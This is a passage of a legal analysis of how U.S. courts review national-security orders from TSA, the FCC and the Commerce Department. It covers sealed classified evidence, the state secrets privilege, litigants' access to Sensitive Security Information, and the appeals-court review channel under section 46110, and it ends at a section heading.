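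Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result in *TikTok*, was pleased that his colleagues had set the classified evidence aside. He thought secret evidence in court raised obvious constitutional concerns, because people usually have a right to see the evidence against them and show that it is untrue. On this view, setting such evidence aside protects the challenger, who has had a chance to answer every reason the court gives, and lets outsiders check the reasoning. It also encourages agencies to justify themselves in public. The FCC wrote an order that could survive without its surveillance evidence, and TSA filled the railway directives with published warnings about Russian and Chinese hackers.

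On a more sceptical reading, the secret evidence may still influence the result. Judges who have read an alarming intelligence report cannot forget it, and it may make them more willing to believe the public version or defer to the agency. In *Grand Trunk* the judges wrote that they had "no cause to distrust" the government's public intelligence reports on foreign hackers, but a reader cannot know whether the sealed reports made them more confident. The company cannot test that influence either, because the court has formally declared that there was none.

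The public reasons in these four cases are detailed enough to explain the results, which favours the more generous reading. The sceptics make a stronger point about the order in which judges work. A court could first decide whether the public record is sufficient and open the sealed file only if it is not. The trial judge in DJI's case did this and found no need to look at the unredacted version of the government's report.

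Disclaiming the secret evidence also leaves unresolved whether the government was entitled to withhold it. China Telecom had separately fought to see the surveillance evidence, and a trial judge had refused. The D.C. Circuit threw out that refusal as moot on the day it upheld the FCC's order, without deciding whether the company should have seen the evidence (*USA v. China Telecom (Americas) Corporation*, 2022). JURIST's *US appeals court rejects China state-owned company's challenge to FCC revocation* (2022) explained that the dispute was moot because the evidence no longer mattered.

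### When the sealed file helps the challenger

Secret evidence can also damage the government's case. On 22 December 2025 the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, the federal agency that leases the seabed for energy projects, halted construction of five offshore wind farms based on a classified military assessment. Its orders were short and nearly identical. All five developers sued, and the government gave each court a sealed declaration that only the judge could read.

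The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reports that four judges blocked all five orders within six weeks. The government had argued that national security deserved almost total deference, but several judges could not follow its reasoning. The Justice Department (2026) said in a public brief in one case that the risks "arise from the operation of" the wind farm, yet the bureau had stopped construction and let working turbines continue. Judge Brian Murphy called this "irrational" in the case of Vineyard Wind, off Massachusetts, where 44 of 62 turbines were already generating power. Storrow (2026), in *Judge stays feds' Vineyard Wind stop order*, quoted him as finding that the record did not justify the halt, even with the classified information.

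Judge Royce Lamberth asked why the bureau had waited a month to act on such an urgent report. According to the National Law Review, he concluded that the "purportedly new classified information" did not explain a complete stop to work on Revolution Wind, off Rhode Island. In Virginia, Judge Jamar Walker noticed inconsistencies between the sealed and unsealed parts of the government's evidence but did not say what they were.

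The developers could have pointed out the problem with the working turbines, since it was visible from the orders, but only someone with access to both versions could have found the inconsistencies that Walker saw. A rule that barred judges from opening sealed files would therefore protect careless agencies as well as challengers. A judge's private reading of a sealed file is least troubling when the judge uses it to look for faults in the government's case, because the absent party has nothing to rebut.

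Dominion Energy, which was building the Virginia project, also had employees with security clearances. Walker ordered the government to say by 31 December whether it would share the classified information with cleared employees or lawyers, according to Information Charlottesville's *Next court date is January 16 for Dominion's suit* (2026). Mountain Media News reported that the government answered that sharing classified information outside the lawsuit was a separate process from the questions before the court. The exchange shows a practical limit on what *Al Haramain* offers, since even a cleared lawyer needs the executive branch's agreement to see a particular secret. Judges are reluctant to overrule a refusal.

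The judges relied only on the Administrative Procedure Act. They did not decide whether the halts had violated due process or whether a detailed assessment of each site would have succeeded. The rulings also did not prevent the government from trying again on other grounds. In October 2026 it moved to withdraw its approval of Revolution Wind, which was about to reach full output, as Moritz (2026) reported in *Trump administration seeks to rescind approval for Revolution Wind*.

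### The state secrets privilege

The government gives a judge a sealed file so that the judge will consider its contents. The state secrets privilege instead lets the government keep information out of a lawsuit entirely if disclosure would endanger national security. The head of the department responsible must consider the matter personally and make a formal claim. If the judge accepts the claim, neither side can use the information, and the judge cannot weigh it in deciding who should win.

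The Supreme Court set out the modern rules for the state secrets privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Three widows had sued over the crash of a military aircraft that was testing secret equipment, and they sought the official accident report. The Court did not read the report before upholding the Air Force's refusal to produce it. The report, made public decades later, described maintenance failures and contained little about the equipment. The case is a reason for judges to read a document before accepting a claim that it must stay secret.

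The state secrets privilege usually hurts whoever needs the information to prove a case, often the person suing the government. Sibel Edmonds, a former FBI translator, sued over her dismissal and lost when the government invoked the privilege. The D.C. Circuit affirmed in *Edmonds v. Department of Justice* (2005). The Al-Haramain charity met the same obstacle in a lawsuit alleging that the government had spied on it. The government had accidentally given the charity a secret document that appeared to help its case. In *Al-Haramain Islamic Foundation, Inc. v. Bush* (2007), Judge McKeown wrote that the privilege did not bar the suit itself but did cover the document, and that without the document the charity could not show it had been a target.

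When the government defends its own order, the burden shifts to the agency, which must justify what it did from the record it had. If the agency claims the privilege over its best evidence, the judge cannot consider that evidence and must decide whether the rest is enough. Suppose TSA fined a railway for failing to disconnect a device, and its only proof that the device was dangerous was an intercepted message. If TSA claimed the privilege, the message would stay secret, but the judge might overturn the fine. TSA would do better to ask for private review, which would also keep the message secret but let the judge consider it. This is why agencies in cases like *Jifry* and *Khalid* ask judges to read their evidence in private instead of claiming the privilege.

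The privilege could still hurt a company whose defence depends on something secret. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), the Navy had cancelled a contract for a stealth aircraft and wanted its money back. The contractors answered that the government had withheld technical knowledge they needed, but state secrets made that defence impossible to try. The Supreme Court refused to let the government collect as if the contractors had no defence. It also awarded the contractors nothing, leaving both sides where they had been before they sued. The same outcome would let a company resisting a fine keep its money. But the justices limited their reasoning to government contracts, and a regulator would argue that a company should not escape a security rule because its defence is secret.

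### When the public evidence is not enough

*China Telecom* and similar rulings leave open what happens when an agency needs its secret evidence to win. The government's best precedents on this question involve individuals. In *Jifry*, TSA's case against the pilots depended on classified reports, and the court upheld the revocation of their certificates. In *Khalid*, the judges considered the public and sealed records together and did not say whether the public record alone would have been enough.

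*Khalid* also limits the practice. Quoting an older decision, the judges said that courts may decide a case on one-sided secret evidence "only in the most extraordinary circumstances". The government must properly invoke a privilege, show compelling security concerns and first make public as much of the material as it safely can. The judges treated aviation safety as a field where these conditions can be met. An order about a company's ordinary business software would be harder to call extraordinary, though an agency might succeed if it could point to an attack in progress.

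In 2010 the D.C. Circuit said it had not yet decided whether due process allows a group to be listed as a terrorist organisation when the listing depends critically on classified evidence the group has never seen. The court was considering a challenge by the People's Mojahedin, an Iranian opposition group, and observed that classified evidence had not been essential in any of its earlier listing cases.

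DJI's case came close to that question, though under the Administrative Procedure Act rather than the Constitution. To keep DJI on its list, the Defense Department had to find that the company "contributes to the Chinese defense industrial base". It gave DJI a report with the whole explanation for that finding blacked out. The trial judge thought the public evidence supported the finding anyway, but the appeals court disagreed and sent the case back. It upheld another finding, that DJI receives Chinese state assistance, because the basis for that one was partly public. The department had cited a news article about the subsidies and tax breaks that come with an official status DJI holds, and DJI had been able to argue about what the article meant.

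A court could read the sealed explanation for the blacked-out finding and uphold the listing if the explanation is persuasive. Congress allows the department to submit classified information privately in such cases, but that does not settle how far a judge may rely on it alone. A court could instead ask for an unclassified summary, as the Ninth Circuit wanted in *Al Haramain*, so that DJI could respond usefully before the judge decides. This would be better because the department has so far given DJI its conclusion without any reasons.

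The dispute over DJI's older listing may end without a ruling on the department's secret explanation for it. In June 2026 the department published a new list with several public reasons for including DJI, as a 2024 amendment now requires. Garcia left open whether this could make the dispute moot.

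## Who may see Sensitive Security Information in a lawsuit

Congress has given some civil litigants a way to read Sensitive Security Information (SSI), the unclassified transport-security information that TSA keeps from the public, although civil litigants have no general right to read classified evidence. A company that receives a directive does not need this route to read it, because SSI rules already give the company and its lawyers access. Passengers, bereaved families and people on watchlists do need it, and until 2006 TSA could refuse them all access, even when their lawyers had passed its background checks.

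### TSA's refusals before 2006

In *The Battle For Production of Aviation Security Documents*, Pounian writes that before September 2001, the Federal Aviation Administration generally let lawyers in airline cases read SSI on strict terms of confidentiality. His firm represented families of people killed in the September 11 attacks. His example is the 1992 trial over the bombing of a Pan Am aircraft above Lockerbie, Scotland. Government lawyers attended, and whenever SSI came up, the court cleared the room and sealed the evidence. The jury found that Pan Am's wilful misconduct in failing to follow security procedures was a cause of the bombing.

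TSA ended this practice. A passenger named Chowdhury challenged the new policy after Northwest Airlines kept him off a flight in October 2001, allegedly because of his race and national origin. Northwest withheld documents from him and stopped an employee from answering almost seventy questions at a pretrial deposition. TSA reviewed the disputed documents and written answers and designated parts of them as SSI. Chowdhury then asked the court to let his lawyers, but not him, see the material.

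The federal trial court in San Francisco refused Chowdhury access to the information in April 2004, according to FindLaw's *Aviation Law Alert* (2004). Judge Charles Breyer held that the secrecy statute allowed TSA to create a privilege, a legal right to withhold evidence. Because Congress had written an exception for its own committees, he inferred that it had not meant to make one for litigants. He rejected Chowdhury's due-process objection because a privilege applies however much the other side needs the evidence. Chowdhury could challenge TSA's labelling of information only in a federal appeals court.

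Breyer's reading of the statute was reasonable, but TSA's evidence for its policy was thin. TSA cited intelligence that al-Qaeda operatives had learned about weaknesses at American airports from the media and other public sources. That supports keeping SSI out of newspapers, but it does not suggest that lawyers under a court order had leaked any. The ruling also favoured Northwest, whose lawyers could study the screening rules to prepare a defence, while Chowdhury's lawyers could not find out whether the staff had followed them.

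### Depositions in the September 11 cases

Judge Alvin Hellerstein faced the same policy on a larger scale in New York, where he was hearing about 300 death and injury claims over the September 11 attacks. Hellerstein (2006) recalled in *In re September 11 Litigation* that TSA joined the litigation in 2002 to protect SSI and proposed, as one option, clearing a limited number of lawyers. Thirteen of the families' lawyers passed its checks, but in February 2004 TSA reversed its position and refused to show them any SSI.

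Yet TSA gave SSI to the defence lawyers of Zacarias Moussaoui, whom the government was prosecuting over the plot. According to Pounian, TSA justified this by saying that the government needed the disclosure to pursue its criminal case. That explains the exception, but not why thirteen lawyers whom TSA had vetted were too great a risk.

The secrecy also hampered the airlines. Their lawyers told Hellerstein that much of the protected material was "at the heart of their defense", because it set the standard of care they had to meet. They also risked penalties if a witness disclosed SSI. TSA nevertheless refused to attend the depositions and expected the airlines' lawyers to object on its behalf. It suggested that the families' lawyers could ask a question, leave the room while the witness answered, and come back to ask the next one.

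Hellerstein had no power to decide what was SSI, since only appeals courts can review TSA's final orders. But he could regulate how lawyers questioned witnesses in his cases. In March 2006 he ordered that cleared lawyers could ask questions and hear the answers. A cleared stenographer would be present, and TSA's lawyers could attend. Both copies of the transcript would go to TSA, which had 30 days to mark the SSI. The families' lawyers would then receive a redacted version. They would know what the witness had said, but would have to challenge TSA's markings in an appeals court before using the redacted parts.

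TSA then agreed to send its lawyers, but claimed a broad right to silence witnesses, even about facts that the official commission on the attacks had published. Hellerstein set limits in a second order in May, *In Re September 11 Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2006). Lawyers could ask only about security measures in force around and before the attacks. TSA could stop an answer only if it had already ruled that the information was SSI or the answer fell within one of the sixteen categories in its regulations. Otherwise the witness had to answer, and TSA could rule on the information later. Those categories include airlines' whole security programmes, so TSA could still block a lot of testimony.

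### What section 525(d) requires

Hellerstein had devised these arrangements without a statute on access to SSI. Congress supplied one in October 2006, in section 525(d) of the Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2007. It applies to civil cases in the federal district courts and works in six steps:

1. The party must show a substantial need for relevant SSI in preparing its case.
2. It must show that it cannot get substantially equivalent information elsewhere without undue hardship.
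3. The party or its lawyer undergoes a criminal history check and a terrorism assessment like those for aviation workers.
4. The judge makes a protective order, which sets the terms of access and guards against unnecessary disclosure.
5. TSA or its parent department may object. It must demonstrate, from the checks or from the sensitivity of the information, that access "presents a risk of harm to the nation".
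6. If the judge grants access, the government can appeal at once, and the appeals court reviews both the evidence and the terms of the order afresh.

The first two steps resemble the ordinary rule for obtaining documents that the other side prepared for trial. A judge might ask whether a witness could supply the same facts, or whether a published report contains them. Anyone who gains access and then breaks the SSI rules risks a civil penalty of up to $50,000 for each violation.

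The fifth step is the biggest change from *Chowdhury*. In that case, TSA's opinion that disclosure would be harmful was enough to defeat the request, but TSA now has to prove a risk to a judge. The government still has some advantages because Congress did not specify how large the risk must be and judges tend to defer to security agencies. The statute also lets the government appeal immediately if it loses, but does not give that right to a litigant whose request the judge refuses.

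Section 525(d) refers only to proceedings in a district court, which leaves a larger gap for people who challenge TSA itself. Gilmore's case over the identification rule belonged in an appeals court because he was contesting a TSA order, so the statute would not have helped him.

The September 11 litigation continued for five years after Congress passed the statute. According to Kearney's *September 11 families argue for security papers release*, more than 90 families had sued, and all but three had settled by the time relatives asked Hellerstein to release more than 200 depositions and almost a million pages of documents. The statute's contribution is hard to separate from that of Hellerstein's earlier orders, which had already admitted cleared lawyers to the depositions. Access for lawyers did not make the information public. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which supported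 unsealing the records, noted that neither the families nor the media were asking for SSI. They objected to the defendants' power to mark documents as trade secrets. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that the family of Mark Bavis, a passenger on the United flight that hijackers flew into the World Trade Center, settled the last death claim in September 2011, weeks before trial.

### From the No-Fly list to a secret argument about venue

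Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, had sued after police detained her at San Francisco airport in 2005 because she was on the No-Fly list. In *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland et al*, the trial judge used the new statute to order the government to produce some of the SSI at issue. He left the rest undisclosed because she had not shown enough need for it. The 2013 trial revealed that an FBI agent had put her on the list by filling in a form incorrectly.

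Ibrahim wanted SSI to prove her case, but in *Khairullah* the government wanted to use it against the plaintiffs. Fifteen Muslim plaintiffs had sued in Massachusetts to challenge the federal terrorist watchlist, and the government asked to move the case to Washington. It argued in its public brief that Washington would be more convenient. In a secret brief, it also argued, based on facts it would not reveal, that at least one plaintiff lacked standing, the personal stake needed to sue.

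Judge Mark Mastroianni refused to decide that question in secret. In *Khairullah v. McHenry*, Mastroianni (2025) objected that the government wanted him to rule without hearing from the plaintiffs or even telling them his real reason. Other judges had accepted secret evidence on standing, in one case because the plaintiffs could not conceivably have answered it. Mastroianni thought one plaintiff, Ahmad Mirzay, might be able to answer it. In 2020 a local police department had refused Mirzay a gun licence, writing that he had recently been on the watchlist. Even if he was no longer on it, he could argue that the listing was still harming him.

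The plaintiffs argued that information must originate with TSA in some meaningful way to count as SSI, and Mastroianni rejected this. But he found that they had a substantial need for the secret filings and no other way to get the information, because the government does not tell people whether they are on the watchlist. He ordered the government to give the filings to the plaintiffs' lawyers, but not to the plaintiffs themselves, once the lawyers had passed the background checks and he had approved a protective order.

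Letting a party's lawyer see the information is better than having the judge read it privately, though still imperfect. The lawyer can test the government's legal argument and spot inconsistencies, but cannot ask the client about a secret allegation. That limit matters more when the dispute is about why the government put someone on a list than when it is about whether he is on it.

The government asked Mastroianni to reconsider. In March 2025 he let it redact the plaintiffs' watchlist status, which was not needed to decide where the case should be heard, but he rejected most of the other redactions it wanted. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Khairullah v. Garland* shows a stay later that month and an order on a protective order in June. The last entry is from July 2025, with no ruling on the transfer, and the Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in April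 2026. *Khairullah* is therefore one trial judge's view of a preliminary dispute, and other courts do not have to follow it.

### Robert MacLean's text message

A lawyer who gains access under section 525(d) receives material that the government has identified as SSI, but other people may handle SSI without knowing that TSA regards it as such. Robert MacLean was a federal air marshal, an armed officer who travels in plain clothes on passenger flights. In July 2003 TSA briefed marshals about a possible al-Qaeda hijacking plot. A few days later it sent him an unencrypted text message, with no SSI marking, that cancelled overnight missions from Las Vegas until early August. A supervisor told him the cancellations were meant to save money on hotels.

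MacLean thought the cancellation was dangerous and illegal. He complained inside the department without success, then told a reporter at MSNBC. Members of Congress protested, and TSA restored the missions within a day. The agency later discovered he was the source and fired him in April 2006 for disclosing SSI. It did not issue a formal order declaring the message SSI until August 2006, four months after firing him and three years after the disclosure.

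In *MacLean v. Department of Homeland Security* (2008), the Ninth Circuit rejected MacLean's argument that TSA could not apply the label retroactively. It held that TSA had only applied the regulation in force in 2003, which already protected details of air marshals' deployments. The court added that MacLean could still contest his dismissal before the board that hears federal employees' appeals, and argue there that the regulation was unclear and that he had acted in good faith.

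The Supreme Court ruled for MacLean in the dispute over his dismissal, by seven votes to two, in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015). Federal law protects employees who reveal a serious danger to public safety, unless the disclosure is "specifically prohibited by law". Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a regulation is not a "law" here, because elsewhere in the same statute Congress wrote "law, rule, or regulation" when it meant all three. He added that the SSI statute did not itself forbid the disclosure, because it required TSA to make regulations and let the agency decide what they would cover. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with Justice Anthony Kennedy, thought Congress had prohibited harmful disclosures by ordering TSA to prohibit them.

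The decision saved MacLean's job but left the 2008 ruling on the label in place. It also did not help anyone outside the federal workforce, because the whistleblower law at issue covers federal employees. Suppose an engineer at a pipeline company forwards an unmarked email about a weakness TSA found in the company's network. TSA could later conclude that the email contained SSI and seek a civil penalty. Checking the published categories, as the Ninth Circuit in effect expected MacLean to do, might not have warned the engineer, because one category covers any other information that TSA determines to be SSI, and TSA might not make that determination until after the email is sent.

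A similar problem arose in 2006, when TSA told Hellerstein it could not decide on the spot whether a witness's answer contained SSI, because this required careful comparison with other documents. He replied that TSA therefore could not expect the airlines' lawyers to do it. By the same reasoning, a fair penalty rule would punish a disclosure only if the information was marked or plainly belonged to a specific category.

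### Official findings on overuse

Officials have criticised TSA's use of the SSI label for two decades. The Government Accountability Office found in 2005 that anyone at TSA could apply it. As Pounian noted, the office also criticised the agency for having no way to track SSI documents and too few controls over how staff designated them. Winegar described two consequences of a broad label. In 2003 prosecutors dropped theft and conspiracy charges against a baggage handler in Miami because TSA thought a trial might reveal SSI. TSA also labelled as SSI an entire report on how government investigators had smuggled bomb components through checkpoints at 21 airports, so the public could not officially learn even that the checkpoints had failed.

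Management of the label improved, and in 2007 the accountability office reported that the department had acted on all of its recommendations. But in 2014 *Pseudo-Classification of Executive Branch Documents*, a bipartisan staff report for the House Oversight Committee, found that TSA had improperly withheld some information and had released other information against the advice of its own SSI specialists. In January 2015 the department's inspector general, John Roth, publicly objected to TSA's redactions of his audit of computer security at Kennedy airport in New York, because similar information had appeared in earlier public reports.

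These findings show that TSA's incentives matter, since the agency can use the SSI label to hide its own failures as well as details that would help an attacker. They do not establish what proportion of SSI is harmless. Excessive labeling also delays litigants. TSA had to review documents even in lawsuits over the November 2001 crash of American Airlines Flight 587, which according to Pounian raised no security issues.

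The 2006 act also tried to stop SSI from staying secret indefinitely. In the September 11 cases, TSA had maintained that a security measure lost its protection only when it was obsolete and would not return. The act allowed the release of some SSI after three years, but with wide exceptions. Winegar counted a dozen protected categories, including vulnerability assessments and information from security inspections. Because the act also exempts material in a current directive, TSA can keep an old requirement secret by repeating it in each annual renewal. Nick Schwellenbach of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, had wanted TSA to need a "compelling" reason for continued secrecy, but the act requires only a "rational" one.

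### Why the route stops at classified information

Section 525(d) treats a litigant or lawyer as a "covered person" under the SSI regulations, but that status does not give access to classified information, which requires a security clearance. Passing the background check for SSI does not provide one. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to let an employment board review the substance of the Navy's decision to deny a clearance to a worker at a submarine base, reasoning that this judgement belongs to the executive branch.

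The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets judges in criminal trials approve summaries or other substitutes for classified documents. Congress has not passed a general equivalent for civil cases. The whistleblower law that protected MacLean does not cover public disclosure of information that an executive order requires to be kept secret for national defence or foreign affairs.

One lawsuit can involve both SSI and classified information. At Ibrahim's trial, the government claimed that parts of the evidence were SSI, classified information or state secrets, and that some fell into more than one category, according to Papers, Please! Clearing her lawyers to see SSI could give them access only to evidence that was SSI and nothing more. The government therefore has a reason to rely on classification when it wants to keep evidence from an opponent. It cannot lawfully classify an ordinary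 screening procedure just to defeat a judge's order. But if an official finds that disclosure could damage national security, section 525(d) gives the judge no power to override that finding.

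## Which court can hear a challenge, and when

Under 49 U.S.C. 46110, most challenges to TSA orders go directly to the federal appeals courts instead of starting in the district courts, where federal trials take place. The statute sets a short deadline and restricts arguments that were not first raised with the agency, so a company that files late or leaves out an argument can lose a strong case. Companies challenging export-control orders do not face these two restrictions, but they have far fewer grounds for a challenge.

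### A petition under section 46110

The U.S. Code's *Judicial review* section allows anyone with a "substantial interest" in a TSA order to petition the D.C. Circuit or the appeals court for the area where they live or have their main place of business. The petition is due within 60 days after TSA issues the order, even if the person affected has not heard of it, although the court may accept a late petition if there were "reasonable grounds" for the delay. A 2003 amendment extended the section to orders under section 114(l), the authority for the pipeline and rail directives.

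The judges review the record that TSA files of its own proceeding, without holding a trial. They must accept TSA's findings of fact if "substantial evidence" supports them, even if other evidence contradicts them. They can suspend the order during the case for good cause, and set aside all or part of it at the end. They may consider an objection only if someone raised it with TSA first, or had a "reasonable ground" for not doing so.

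Suing in the wrong court does not always end a challenge. The Ninth Circuit took over Gilmore's case from the trial court, and a trial judge sent Khalid's No-Fly claims to the D.C. Circuit, according to the ruling on FindLaw.

### Spokane's lost arguments

The D.C. Circuit applied the rule on prior objections strictly in a case brought by Spokane's airport board. Spokane's most serious argument was that the oversight board had never ratified the emergency cybersecurity amendment, but Spokane had not mentioned ratification when it asked TSA to reconsider the amendment. Its lawyer told the court that the request had at least cited the relevant regulations. The court replied that "merely gesturing" at a regulation is not enough, because an objection must be specific enough to alert the agency. Spokane lost two narrower arguments about TSA's regulations for the same reason.

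The result was fair to Spokane because it had the amendment's text and a chance to object. TSA could have sought ratification when the board met on 20 April 2023, after Spokane asked for reconsideration and before TSA refused.

An objection raised by another party can count, as the same court held in *Muir v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2025), so an industry association can protect its members by putting every plausible objection on file. The D.C. Circuit also applies the bar even when the government does not ask for it, because it treats the rule as a limit on its own power. The judges acknowledged that the Supreme Court now treats most such rules as procedural requirements that the government can waive, but they followed their own precedent.

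### Objecting to an order nobody has shown you

A passenger who has never seen an order can hardly object to it in time, which seems a good reason to invoke both "reasonable ground" exceptions. But the exceptions excuse only a late challenge and a failure to object. The passenger must still identify an order and explain why it is unlawful.

Sai, a frequent traveller who goes by one name and uses gender-neutral pronouns, faced this problem. In November 2015, according to Sai's account in *Sai v. Neffenger*, they petitioned the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, to review all of TSA's "orders". They also asked the judges to strike down section 46110 itself. According to Papers, Please!'s *Are TSA actions subject to judicial review?*, Sai argued that the section denies due process because it rules out discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, and makes courts defer too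 much to TSA's version of the facts.

In February 2021 the First Circuit accepted part of TSA's record privately and refused to clear Sai to read it. Its order in *Sai v. David P. Pekoske* (2021) required Sai to describe any orders they reasonably believed the sealed pages might contain, and to argue "hypothetically" that each would be illegal. The judges deciding the case could then compare those arguments with the sealed pages. The court reasoned that a petition exists to challenge specific orders, not to investigate an agency's policies in general.

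This could work for a simple rule whose existence a traveller can guess from what happens at the checkpoint, but it would work badly if the unlawful part were an exception or a numerical threshold, which nobody can guess. Papers, Please!'s *"Hypothetical" briefing ordered in TSA lawsuit* (2021) added that the record TSA compiles for a secret order will contain no objections. The "reasonable ground" exception should prevent that from defeating a challenge. The lack of contrary evidence is harder to fix, because the judges must rely on a record that no opponent has had a chance to add to.

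### Whether the channel shields secret orders

Jonathan Corbett, a lawyer who had sued TSA over body scanners, took on Sai's case for free. Corbett (2021) argued in *Opening Brief of Petitioner Sai* that Congress designed section 46110 for individual disputes, such as the loss of a pilot's licence. In those cases the agency has already held a hearing and gathered evidence from both sides, so a trial would only repeat the work. He wrote that since 2011 TSA had claimed almost any written policy was an "order", and that several courts had agreed. The Fourth Circuit did so in a body-scanner case, Justia's *Jonathan Blitz v. Janet Napolitano*. Corbett wanted challenges to general policies to go to district courts, where the parties can question witnesses.

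The Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, filed a brief supporting Sai in *Sai v. TSA* (Kritikos and Hogarth, 2021). It urged the judges to reject what it saw as TSA's effort to immunise its screening policies. TSA had raised the same defence against the institute's class action over cash seizures.

Corbett was right that a general policy often has no real record. His history is less convincing, because the Ninth Circuit had treated the airline identification directive as an order in 2006, five years before the change he described. The 2003 amendment is a bigger problem for him because it refers to section 114(l), under which TSA issues general regulations and emergency directives. Congress evidently wanted appeals courts to review at least some orders that apply to a whole industry.

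Defenders of such channels usually argue that they are quick and produce one answer for the whole country, but in practice they have only partly done so. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corp* (2025), the Supreme Court majority explained that a similar statute avoids the delay and uncertainty of many lawsuits in many trial courts. This is a real benefit to a railway that must decide whether to rebuild its network. Yet review has been fairly slow. The D.C. Circuit ruled on Spokane's petition almost three years after TSA issued the amendment, and Sai waited more than five years for a briefing schedule. Courts could also reach different answers, because a challenger can choose between the D.C. Circuit and its home circuit.

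Requiring some challenges to go to an appeals court can split one dispute in two. Khalid was on both the terrorist watchlist and the narrower No-Fly list, which only an appeals court could review. According to the companion ruling on FindLaw, a trial judge dismissed his watchlist claims because taking him off the watchlist would automatically have taken him off the No-Fly list. That would have set aside a TSA order, which the judge had no power to do. Khalid had to bring a separate appeal.

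### Waiting to be fined

A company might prefer to contest a directive only after TSA fines it, which is usually long after the 60-day deadline has passed. *McLaughlin* improves its chances, although that case involved junk faxes rather than security directives.

A chiropractic practice sued the healthcare company McKesson over unsolicited fax advertisements, on behalf of everyone who received them. During the case, the FCC issued an order saying that the law does not cover faxes received through online services. Nobody petitioned against the order within the 60 days allowed by the Hobbs Act, which governs review of FCC orders. The trial court treated the order as binding, which left the practice with a claim for $6,000 over 12 faxes.

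The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the trial court should have interpreted the law for itself. Justice Brett Kavanaugh divided review statutes into three groups. Some, such as the Clean Water Act, expressly forbid a challenge during later enforcement, and others expressly allow one. A third group, which includes the Hobbs Act, does neither, and under those statutes a party may still contest the agency's reading of the law when someone tries to enforce it. Kavanaugh added that barring a defendant from raising such a challenge could violate due process if the defendant had no foreseeable reason to sue within the 60 days. A company that did not know about a secret order would fit that description.

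Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, objected that a company could now transport plutonium by air in violation of a nuclear safety rule and challenge the rule only if it was caught. But she would also have allowed a late challenge by a party that had no adequate opportunity to petition, such as a new business. All nine justices therefore left open at least some late challenges by defendants that had no practical way to sue in time.

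The majority in *McLaughlin* did not discuss section 46110, but the section seems to fall in the same category as the Hobbs Act. It gives appeals courts exclusive power to "affirm, amend, modify, or set aside" an order, and no provision forbids a party from challenging the order later as a defence. It also lacks the Hobbs Act's wording on the power to "determine the validity" of an order, which the government relied on in that case.

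But a company might never reach a trial court. *McLaughlin* concerns enforcement in court, whereas the Federal Aviation Administration can impose penalties through its own process. A party fined that way goes to an appeals court under section 46110, according to eCFR's *Judicial review of a final decision and order*. If TSA used a similar process, the company would again need to have raised its objections with the agency. It should therefore challenge both the directive and the fine at the first opportunity.

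A company that has already petitioned and lost usually cannot try again. Canadian National could not simply reargue *Grand Trunk* when fined, and trial judges under the Chicago appeals court would have to follow that ruling in other railways' cases. A win might also have little effect beyond the case at hand. According to the *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corp* (2025), that ruling lets courts and agencies hold conflicting interpretations of the same statute. The comment quotes Justice Neil Gorsuch's remark in an earlier case that the agency's order "stands today as well as it did yesterday". Since fines can also mount in the meantime, waiting makes most sense for a company that found out about the order too late to petition.

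### Export controls

The Commerce Department restricts exports of civilian technology with military uses under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Section 46110 does not apply to these restrictions, so a challenger sues in a district court and has no 60-day deadline. But 50 U.S.C. 4821 exempts the department's work under the Act from most of the APA, including its provisions on notice and comment and judicial review, so a company cannot use the APA to argue that a licence requirement is arbitrary or that the department should have asked for comments.

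This immunity dates back at least to the 1979 export statute, which the National Academies, which advise the government on science, noted was the only major statute to exempt Commerce from APA review. In a March 2025 notice, Secretary of State Marco Rubio declared cross-border trade a foreign affairs function, which would exempt it from APA rulemaking requirements. Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* (2025) quoted lawyers who expected courts to decide for themselves whether trade is such a function. A former official thought the notice would make little immediate difference to export rules, partly because the 2018 Act already had its own exemption.

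The exemption does not cover section 552, so a company accused of breaking an unpublished export rule that it never received could still invoke that section's duty to publish. The Act also preserves a formal hearing before the department imposes a civil penalty.

Otherwise a challenger needs a constitutional claim, such as the due-process claim that Ralls won over its wind farms, or a claim that the department acted beyond its powers. Claims that the department exceeded its powers rarely succeed, because the department must have plainly gone beyond what Congress allowed. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, made such a claim after Commerce put it on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence to receive American goods. Commerce had listed the company over human rights abuses, a ground that the relevant part of the Act does not mention. *BIS Meets Loper Bright* (Moloney,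 2025) reports that the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government in 2022 because the Act lets the Secretary of Commerce take the actions needed to carry it out.

Showing that officials exceeded their powers is even harder without knowing why they acted. Moloney says notices of new listings often give little explanation. Moloney thinks *Loper Bright* gives listed companies a new way to challenge the department's decisions, but expects courts to keep upholding them. The case may help companies less than that suggests, because it relied heavily on section 706 of the APA, one of the sections that the export statute excludes.

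### Customers and other third parties

An order can hurt a company's customers more than the company itself. To sue, a customer needs standing, which means an injury that the order caused and that a court can remedy. Suppose the Commerce Department stops a software company from supplying a hospital abroad. The hospital can easily show that it has lost the software, but it may struggle to show that winning would restore it, because the supplier might still decline to provide it for its own reasons. A contract, or the supplier's promise to resume service, would help. Customers who sued over Anthropic's models in 2026 had to meet the same test.

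The defendant must also be someone whose order the court can change. In *Busic v. TSA* (2023), the D.C. Circuit noted that it had once found it could not remedy any injury in petitions about the No-Fly list, because TSA then had no authority to issue orders about who was on the list.

A regulated company can wait to be fined before it challenges an order, but its customers cannot. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, highlights this point in *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), in which a merchant challenged a rule on debit-card fees. The rule bound payment networks, so nobody would enforce it against the merchant. The Supreme Court held that the general six-year limit on suing the government began when the rule first harmed the merchant. Under section 46110, however, the 60 days run from the date of the order, so a customer harmed after that period would have to ask the court to excuse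 the delay.

### When the government withdraws an order

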